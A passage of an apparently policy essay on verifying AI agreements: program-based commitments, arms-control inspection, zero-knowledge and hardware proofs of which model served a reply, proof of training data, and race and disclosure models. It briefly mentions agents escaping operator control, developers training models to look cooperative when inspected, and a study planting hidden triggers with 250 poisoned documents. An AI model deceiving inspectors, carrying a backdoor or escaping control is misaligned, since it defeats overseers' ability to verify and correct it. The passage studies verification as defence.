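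Signed logs of which model is running could show which version made a promise and whether its operator replaced it before the promise came due. They would also help investigators after an incident, and might have let OpenAI trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents sooner. But an agent that has escaped its operator's control may not carry an identifier or write to the log, so these measures work best for agents whose owners want others to recognise them.

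An AI model could write a short, readable program for a particular decision, as Kimi K2 did in the experiments, and its owner could commit to following the program's output. A payment system might hold both sides' money and release it according to the two programs. Developers would have to agree on a programming language, on what counts as cooperation and on how long a program may run. Programs for three or more players might also need a shared source of random numbers. One reason to settle some of this early is that if each company develops its own format first, their systems may be unable to read each other's programs later.

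*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or code may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems. A readable rule can also reveal too much. If a buyer's program can read that a seller's program accepts any price above 80, it will offer just over 80. The seller would want to show that its program keeps agreements while hiding the lowest price it would take. This is a small version of the problem DiGiovanni and Clifton studied.

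### Why a neural network is not a short program

Readable rules can cover a payment or a delivery, but a frontier model makes most of its decisions inside a neural network. Its weights, instructions and some random numbers determine its behaviour, but the billions of weights contain no readable line such as "cooperate if the other side does". This causes problems for each of the methods above.

| Method | What it needs | The difficulty with a neural network |
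|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | Two identical programs | Different developers' models have different weights, and copies of one model may act differently under different instructions |
| Proof | Code that a proof system can reason about | Proving what a large network will output may be very difficult or impossible |
| Simulation | A working copy of the other system and what it knows | The owner would have to share the weights or run the simulation itself, and the model might notice |
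| Conditional disclosure | A binding commitment about how the other side will use a secret | The other side can check the commitment only by one of the methods above |

The theorems' guarantees don't apply to systems that fail to meet these conditions. Simulation comes closest to working because it doesn't require anyone to understand the program. But it requires access to the weights, which almost every frontier developer treats as its most valuable secret. A more capable system could also probably predict a weaker one much better than the weaker one could predict it.

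Reading does not have to be perfect to be useful, however. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces a system that cooperates only if it predicts that the player will cooperate. If its predictions are right with probability q, the player earns an average of 3q by cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q by defecting. Cooperating earns more once q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 20 instead of 5, q would have to be above about 91 percent. The best score in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's reading test, 88 percent, would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

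That test used short programs whose writers were not trying to fool a language model. A developer who expected other systems to inspect its model could train the model to look cooperative under inspection, and the test did not measure how accurately inspectors would judge such a model. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity, might eventually make this kind of deception harder.

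## Can a claim be checked without giving away the secret?

An AI system that shows a rival its code may earn the rival's trust but weaken its own bargaining position. States face the same problem when they let each other's inspectors count weapons, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why such agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it wanted, so they ask why states rarely allow this.

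### When no inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. In each round, the worried state can attack, build weapons of its own, or offer a share of whatever the two dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm anyway. A lasting deal has to meet two requirements:

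- Inspectors must catch cheating often enough that secret arming does not pay.
- Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal.

Leaving out the model's discount on future rewards, the state that could arm has no reason to cheat secretly if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so inspectors have to notice at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

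Suppose the deal is worth 30 to the inspecting state and attacking is worth 15 + 30τ, because inspectors who see more also find more targets. Attacking becomes the better choice once τ passes one half, so any level of inspection between a third and a half supports a deal. If attacking were worth 15 + 60τ, the safe limit would fall to a quarter, below the third needed to deter cheating, and no level of inspection would work. These numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman's general condition has the same form. A deal is possible only if the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

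Their clearest case is Iraq, which suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington could not rely on its own intelligence either, since Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust arms limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

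These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but they are only three cases. Other scholars also put more weight on domestic politics. The interwar evidence seems the most persuasive, because many of the same governments agreed on ships but failed to agree on aircraft and armies.

The theory suggests that AI will be hard to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble with weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, and a trained model is all of these. Inspectors in a data centre may also be close to other secrets, such as customers' files or military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that new technology may not help, because tools that improve monitoring can improve espionage too. A useful tool would let inspectors check the claim while revealing as little else as possible.

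### Limiting what inspectors can see

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice, but limited the detail their cameras could record. It eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. The cameras could distinguish a tank from a truck, but were not allowed to show details smaller than about 30 centimetres. The observed state could examine the aircraft beforehand and put its own people on board, and every member could obtain the pictures.

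The Open Skies treaty came into force in 2002. The United States later accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and of using its own flights to study American infrastructure as possible targets. The United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees from the remaining members that they would not share their photographs with the United States. The treaty's limits on cameras had worked, but they could not control how a government used photographs it had taken legally. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, counts Open Skies among several abandoned treaties that had made East-West competition more predictable.

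Inspections of nuclear warheads need stricter limits, because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. Since the 1990s, engineers have built prototypes with an information barrier, a sealed box that measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. Inspectors may fear that the host has rigged the light, while the host may fear that the box secretly stores the measurement. To address both fears, the two sides can build several simple boxes and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

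In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret at all:

1. The host secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with starting counts, which form the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce.
2. A neutron beam passes through the object and adds to the counts.
3. If the object is genuine, every detector ends with about the same total. One might start at 300 and gain 700, while its neighbour starts at 600 and gains 400. The inspectors see only the uniform total of 1,000.
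4. The host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which to use on a warhead they already trust and which on the object in question. A host that prepared a special set for a fake would have a 50 percent chance of being caught each time, so it would survive five rounds about 3 percent of the time.

Researchers tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. It still needs a trusted warhead for comparison, which inspectors might choose from a deployed missile. But it shows that an inspector can confirm that two objects match without learning what either looks like inside. Cryptographers try to do the same with AI models.

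### Fixing the claim with a commitment

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and finds it safe enough to release. In June the developer says its customers are getting the same model. The evaluator wants to check this, but the developer does not want to hand over the weights. Customers have a similar problem even with open models. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers such checks, asked how a customer could tell the published weights from a version that had been compressed without notice.

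The developer can start with a cryptographic commitment. It combines the weights with a random number, calculates a hash of both and gives the hash to the evaluator. The developer cannot later find different weights that produce the same hash, and the hash does not reveal the weights. The random number matters most when the claim has few possible values. If a company committed to a whole-number test score from 0 to 100 without a random number, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which matched.

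A commitment is easy to make, but the developer could commit to one file and serve another. It could also serve the right weights with different instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists hidden prompts, sampling rules and limits on reasoning among the things a provider can change without customers noticing. The commitment should therefore cover these too, and the evaluator needs a way to link the replies in June to the hash from March.

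### Proving a reply without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof makes this connection without anyone else seeing the weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. While the model calculates a reply, the developer's software records the intermediate values and commits to them as well.
3. The developer must answer random questions about the record, which a false record would almost certainly fail. In practice, a hash of the commitments determines the questions, so the developer cannot choose easy ones.
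4. The software masks its answers with random numbers, so that they show the record is consistent but do not reveal the weights.

Random numbers make it possible to check a large calculation with far less work than repeating it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, someone can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If the tables have 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the usual way takes about a trillion multiplications, while the check takes 300 million. If r comes from a large enough range, a mistake anywhere in C will almost certainly make the two results differ. Proof systems combine more elaborate checks of this kind.

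South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs for evaluations, so a developer could show that a model with private weights had reached a stated score. In the example, the same commitment could then cover both the March test and the June replies. The main difficulty was the amount of computation the proofs required.

Anthropic and its academic and industry partners published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token (a word or part of one). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving took 72 times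 as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load. According to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

Proving every reply would take too much computing, but a developer could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9 percent to its computing. As with Shavit's random checks of chips, about 300 checks would probably expose a developer that secretly used another model for 1 percent of replies. The developer would have to commit to all the replies before it knew which ones the evaluator would choose.

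For now, an honest developer might fail the test. Chips normally round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can change with the number of requests they handle together, so the same prompt does not always produce the same reply. FlashProve avoids this by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. The evaluator would therefore have to test the whole-number version in March, and the developer would have to serve that same version in June.

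The whole-number version may also be slightly worse. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built a rival system and measured this on Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model. The whole-number version's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions, though its score on a large multiple-choice exam was only 1.4 percentage points lower. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve. It also checks random sampling and whether the reply ended where it should, whereas FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete.

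But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. Sable is therefore suitable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof might leak something about the weights. The team proved the protocol's security with formal verification software, but those guarantees do not automatically cover the fast program that most people would use to check proofs. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

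Other methods save effort by checking less. FlashProve-Next, developed by Song, an independent researcher, leaves the ordinary service unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for normal rounding. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 2^−105. Even a developer that made 2^64 attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10 percent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has so far demonstrated complete proofs only on small models, and part of the argument that the newest version hides everything is unfinished.

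*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that produces proofs in milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for an older zero-knowledge system. However, the proofs reveal some of the weights to customers.

### Chips that sign what they run

Secure hardware produces its evidence at almost full speed. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software and the software hashes the weights. To stop the operator from reusing an old statement, the evaluator sends a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing that number and the hashes. The evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash of the weights with the one from March.

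The evaluator also has to examine the software, because a program could load the tested weights but forward customers' questions to another server. To prevent this, customers' encrypted connections should end inside the protected part of the machine, in a program that cannot forward the questions. The statement reveals little beyond the hashes, although an attacker may learn more from the chip's timing or power use.

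This evidence depends on trust in the manufacturer, which could sign false statements or lose control of its signing keys. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat leading manufacturers' protections with inexpensive equipment and, in some cases, forge statements that looked genuine. The manufacturers said they had not designed these protections to resist physical attacks.

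In the example, the developer or its cloud provider has that access. Signed statements are therefore good evidence that no hacker or careless employee has swapped the model, but weaker evidence that a company determined to cheat hasn't done so. A company would risk a lawsuit if someone discovered the forgery. A rival state would risk less and could hire better engineers, so it would probably have to let inspectors guard or seal the machines.

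### Checking how a model changed

Developers often update a model after release. If this one fine-tunes its model in May to correct a fault, the June hash will not match the March hash, even if the developer is honest. The evaluator then needs to know what the May training involved.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer commits to its data and to a random seed, a number that determines the order in which the model sees the data, and saves checkpoints during training. The verifier can repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training, as in Shavit's scheme for monitoring chips, or use a test that takes less computation and relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the later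 checkpoint should predict them noticeably better than the earlier one. If it doesn't, the developer probably did not use them then.

In experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training. But the verifier sees the data and the checkpoints, so the developer has to trust the verifier or the room where it works. A small dishonest addition to the data is also harder to notice than a large one, and it can still do harm. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed only about 250 documents to plant a simple hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights.

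Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle hide the data from the verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 15.7 seconds to prove the part of the calculation it covers for 512 tokens on a model with 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment. Inspectors could use such proofs to check random parts of a run, or perhaps a small update like the one in May, but not all of a frontier model's training data.

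### Repeating the work in a neutral room

Repeating some of the work in a room that both sides trust is less elegant, but it avoids most of the cost of cryptographic proofs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative in case they mature. The inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and commit to the records.
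2. The inspectors then choose random records to check.
3. The operator brings those records and the weights into a room with no outside connection, where both sides have examined the computers.
4. The computers repeat the work and release only the result of the comparison.

In the example, the room would hold a sealed copy of the model from March, and computers in the room would check a sample of the replies from June against that copy. If each check released only "match" or "no match", 1,000 checks would release 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, far too little to contain the model's weights. A person who smuggled in a storage device would be a much greater danger.

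Rounding is a problem here too, because an honest rerun may choose a different token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare a reply with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random seed, and must separate harmless noise from real changes. *TOPLOC* stores compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity, and in its own tests detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Both methods require the verifier to have the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use them, but they suit checks done inside a sealed room.

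The room is the main thing missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists trusted clusters and suitable network devices among the things engineers still have to build. A company and an evaluator could set up a modest version much sooner than two rival states could, because they can rely on courts and need not assume the other side has an intelligence agency. In either case, the network devices would miss any work done on machines they aren't connected to.

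### How far each claim can be checked today

| Claim | Can outsiders check it without learning the secret? |
|---|---|
| A developer wrote its test plan before it saw the results | Yes, if it committed to the plan and later shows it to someone they trust |
| The tested weights produced this reply | In prototypes, for short replies from a whole-number version of the model |
| All customers get the tested model | Only with guarded secure chips, or random checks in a trusted room |
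| A known training run used only the declared data | Only approximately, with a trusted verifier on site |
| The developer has deleted every copy of a model | No |
| The developer has no other model | No |

Unlike the rest, the last two claims are about things the developer might never have recorded. A proof can show that a particular calculation took place, but not that no other calculation did. If a developer trained a second model on chips nobody knew about, its commitments, signed statements and training records for the first model could all still be genuine. The evaluator in the example might confirm that every reply in June came from the model it tested in March, while the developer's own staff were using a far more capable one.

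Inspectors looking for a hidden model have to account for chips, search buildings and question staff, and even then they can only show that one is less likely to exist. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is hardest to avoid in this case. Cryptography can protect the secrets of a data centre that a state has declared, but inspectors who suspect an undeclared one must be able to visit places that the state may have other reasons to keep closed. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on rules for declared data centres and models they offer to the public than on a ban that covers everything either might build.

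## Does knowing how far a rival has got make a race safer?

Even an inspection that protects every secret would let rivals learn how close they are to each other, and they might respond by slowing down or by cutting corners to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study a race to build the first very powerful AI. It concludes that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other.

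### A race in which the highest score wins

Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

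A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The more capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes when µ is large, but taking fewer precautions can easily decide the race when µ is small.

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 both take full precautions if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but its AI would then fail one time in ten. Its overall chance of success would fall from 50 percent to about 0.55 × 0.9, or 49.5 percent.

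If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the other team 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would do this because it prefers a 20 percent chance of success to the zero it gets from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where its rival could catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, compared with 25 percent if each team had known only its own capability.

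Knowledge has the opposite effect when the gap is wide. If the rival's capability were 0.3, the leader would see that nobody could catch it and would take full precautions. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* average over all possible pairs of teams and give these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
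| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, a disaster is several times as likely when both teams know both capabilities as when each knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, which is very unlikely when µ is 10. If they know both, the winner is reckless whenever the two capabilities are close, which happens much more often.

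In the third row, knowing both capabilities makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information increases the danger is therefore too general, as they acknowledge when comparing different levels of enmity. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but governments can't bring it about. Complete ignorance fairly described AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between the last two columns.

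### When a small lead does not settle the race

In that race, a score of 1.01 always beats a score of 1.00. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but drops this assumption. In its version, two states compete, and a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. As m grows without limit, this race approaches the earlier one.

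Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are equally capable. At full enmity, the payoffs imply that each will choose a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two equal states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.02 | 98% |

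Disclosure does little harm in a race that depends largely on luck. Two equal states have little to gain from cutting corners, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race was safer when both capabilities were public if m was below about 6, and safer when each state knew only its own capability if m was higher.

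They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, was spending heavily and kept its work secret. On this account, disclosure helps most early in a race and can do harm near the end.

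The decisiveness of the AI race is hard to measure, as Emery-Xu and colleagues admit. They suggest judging it by how fast and how certain people expect progress to be. By that standard the race has become more decisive since 2023, when they cited a survey of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. But the lead among AI companies has changed often, so a small lead doesn't yet seem to do much to determine who wins. That could change if AI sped up its own development enough for one company to gain a large lead.

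The calming effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work in which a wider gap made the race more dangerous when the rivals were very hostile. Telling a very hostile rival that it is far behind may therefore make it desperate.

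Disclosure can also bring in new competitors, since a successful demonstration shows others what is possible. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

### When rivals can respond to what they see

The teams in both races choose their precautions only once, so no team can make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

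The two economists then assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when companies use models internally before releasing them. The effect depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

- If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay, because each firm earns more by racing.
- If it is high, pacing can last however long the delay is.
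- In between, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

In the middle case, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it gains after its rival finds out. If safety research advances at half a firm's top speed and the rival takes six months to find out, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. With a one-month delay, it would gain only about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend that firms reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This makes pacing possible in more cases, but two firms that expect each other to race may still race.

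This seems to contradict the finding that rivals in a close race are safer not knowing how close they are, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, so each has a reason not to accelerate first. Two developers who have agreed to hold back need to know whether the other is keeping to the agreement, whereas without an agreement, learning that they are almost level mainly gives them a reason to hurry.

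What rivals need to know also depends on where the danger comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. If most of the danger comes from use, rivals need to know what each company is running internally. If most comes from training, they need to know what each company plans to train next, because a report on finished models would come too late.

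### Precautions and intentions

In these simple races, teams can bargain over their precautions but not their capabilities, which are fixed by the time they choose. If the two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 instead have an enmity of 0.5, and both know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. It can then expect 0.6 points and its rival 0.3. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.5 points.

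Both teams would prefer that, but the weaker one could cheat. By cutting its safety to 0.69, it would win the race and expect 0.69 points instead of 0.5. If the leader could see this in time, it could cut its own safety in response, leaving the weaker team with about 0.3. Letting teams see each other's precautions can therefore support an agreement that would fail if they could see only capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about capabilities can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

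Transparency is less reassuring when it shows that a rival is taking no precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that governments may find it harder to accept safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not adopting similar ones. An experiment gives some support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

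The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In comparisons they had not planned, covering the choices of 338 players, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt others too. Still, the results suggest that publishing evidence of one company's carelessness could encourage others to copy it, unless the careless company is also penalised.

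A rival's intentions are harder to observe than its precautions, but misjudging them can start a race that nobody wanted. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American government that speeds up because it assumes China is racing could cause China to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

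Better monitoring cannot fully make up for distrust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development permanently, where each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster, and if they trust each other a great deal, they almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm can wait to see the other stop and neither wants to go first. Monitoring helps once it is fast enough for a firm to stop and have its rival follow almost immediately. A slow inspection system may therefore be no better for governments than having none.

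### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American reaction to Soviet missile claims as an example of how a false belief about a rival can drive a race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

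Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly sharing what it could do. But at least 96 percent of the missiles the United States had in 1965 were added after Washington learned of its mistake. The mistake probably helped start the build-up, but correcting it didn't stop the programme, which by then had money, factories and political support, as a large AI project would. The Soviet government also had little reason to tell the truth, because it hoped to win concessions by exaggerating its strength, an incentive Fearon described.

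Learning about a rival's progress can start a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States learned that it had underestimated Soviet progress. It gave its own delayed programme more priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't show how often disclosure helps or harms.

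### Threatening to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead

A government that learns its rival is about to take a decisive lead could try to stop the rival's project instead of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this threat to create a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence could expect them to sabotage its project, for instance with cyberattacks, so it would have less reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it is describing an incentive that states already have, not advocating attacks on other countries' facilities.

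Threatening to attack a rival's dangerous AI project works as a deterrent only if states can see each other's projects well enough to know when one has become dangerous. Suppose a rival starts such a project in 5 percent of years. Spies notice it 80 percent of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. In 100 years there would be 4 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten. These numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber true ones whenever dangerous projects are rare and spies are not very accurate. On-site inspections could reduce false alarms, so verified information might make this kind of deterrence considerably less dangerous, even if neither side agreed to slow down.

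But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, because what they learn about a data centre could guide an attack on it. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control, and an open threat makes it worse. The state might also move its best work to a hidden site, or commit in advance to automatic retaliation, which could start the kind of commitment race described earlier. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing but warns that deterrence could also be unstable and escalate. For example, a cyberattack on a laboratory could fail and start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

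### What to publish, and at what stage

The race models are too simple for a government to work out from them exactly what to disclose. They do give it some reason to treat disclosing precautions differently from disclosing capabilities, and to be more careful about disclosing capabilities as the outcome starts to depend on small leads.

| Information | While progress is still very uncertain | When a small lead could decide the race |
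|---|---|---|
| Precautions and safety incidents | Publish | Publish, after independent checks |
| Abilities of released models | Publish | Publish, since competitors can test these models anyway |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Publish in broad terms | Show evaluators, who report whether the developer is within agreed limits |
| Plans for larger training runs | Publish in broad terms | Tell regulators or inspectors before training starts |

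For unreleased models, the evaluators' report matters more than the exact score. If two companies have agreed not to exceed a certain level without stronger safeguards, an evaluator who works at both can confirm that each is keeping the agreement without revealing which is ahead or by how much. Evaluators should report often, because a company that races undetected for six months may build a lead that its rival cannot close. If a company breaks the agreement, the evaluator has to tell its rival, even though this could restart the race, because a company that expected the evaluator to stay silent would have much less to fear from cheating.

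The two governments could start with precautions, for example by using their new dialogue to compare how they test models before release. This doesn't require the leader to reveal how far ahead it is, so an American government that wants to protect its lead should find it easier to accept.

They should also decide in advance when to stop publishing the abilities of unreleased models, because they cannot take back what they have revealed. It might be sensible to stop once independent evaluators find that AI is doing enough of a developer's research for a small lead to grow quickly. The evaluators would need to be working inside the companies before then, since a company that has just discovered it is narrowly ahead may be reluctant to let them in.

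## Do companies disclose what counts against them?

A company narrowly ahead in a race may want to hide its progress, and one with a bad safety record has an even clearer reason to say nothing. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence should not work, because customers will treat it as bad news.

### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose four companies sell AI models. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay 80 for A's, 60 for B's, 40 for C's and 20 for D's. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If all four say nothing, customers will pay the average, 50, for any of the models, so A and B both gain by publishing. Customers then know that a silent company must be C or D and will pay only 30, so C publishes too. Customers can then work out that D's model is worth 20, even though D has published nothing.

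A disclosure law would be unnecessary if AI companies behaved this way, but the argument assumes that proof is free and that every company has tested its model. The table returns to the case of a silent company and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Who publishes | What customers pay a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | 20 |
| Publishing costs every company 15 | A and B | 30 |
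| Publishing costs every company 35 | Nobody | 50 |
| Publishing costs A 35 because it gives away a secret, and costs the others nothing | B | About 47 |
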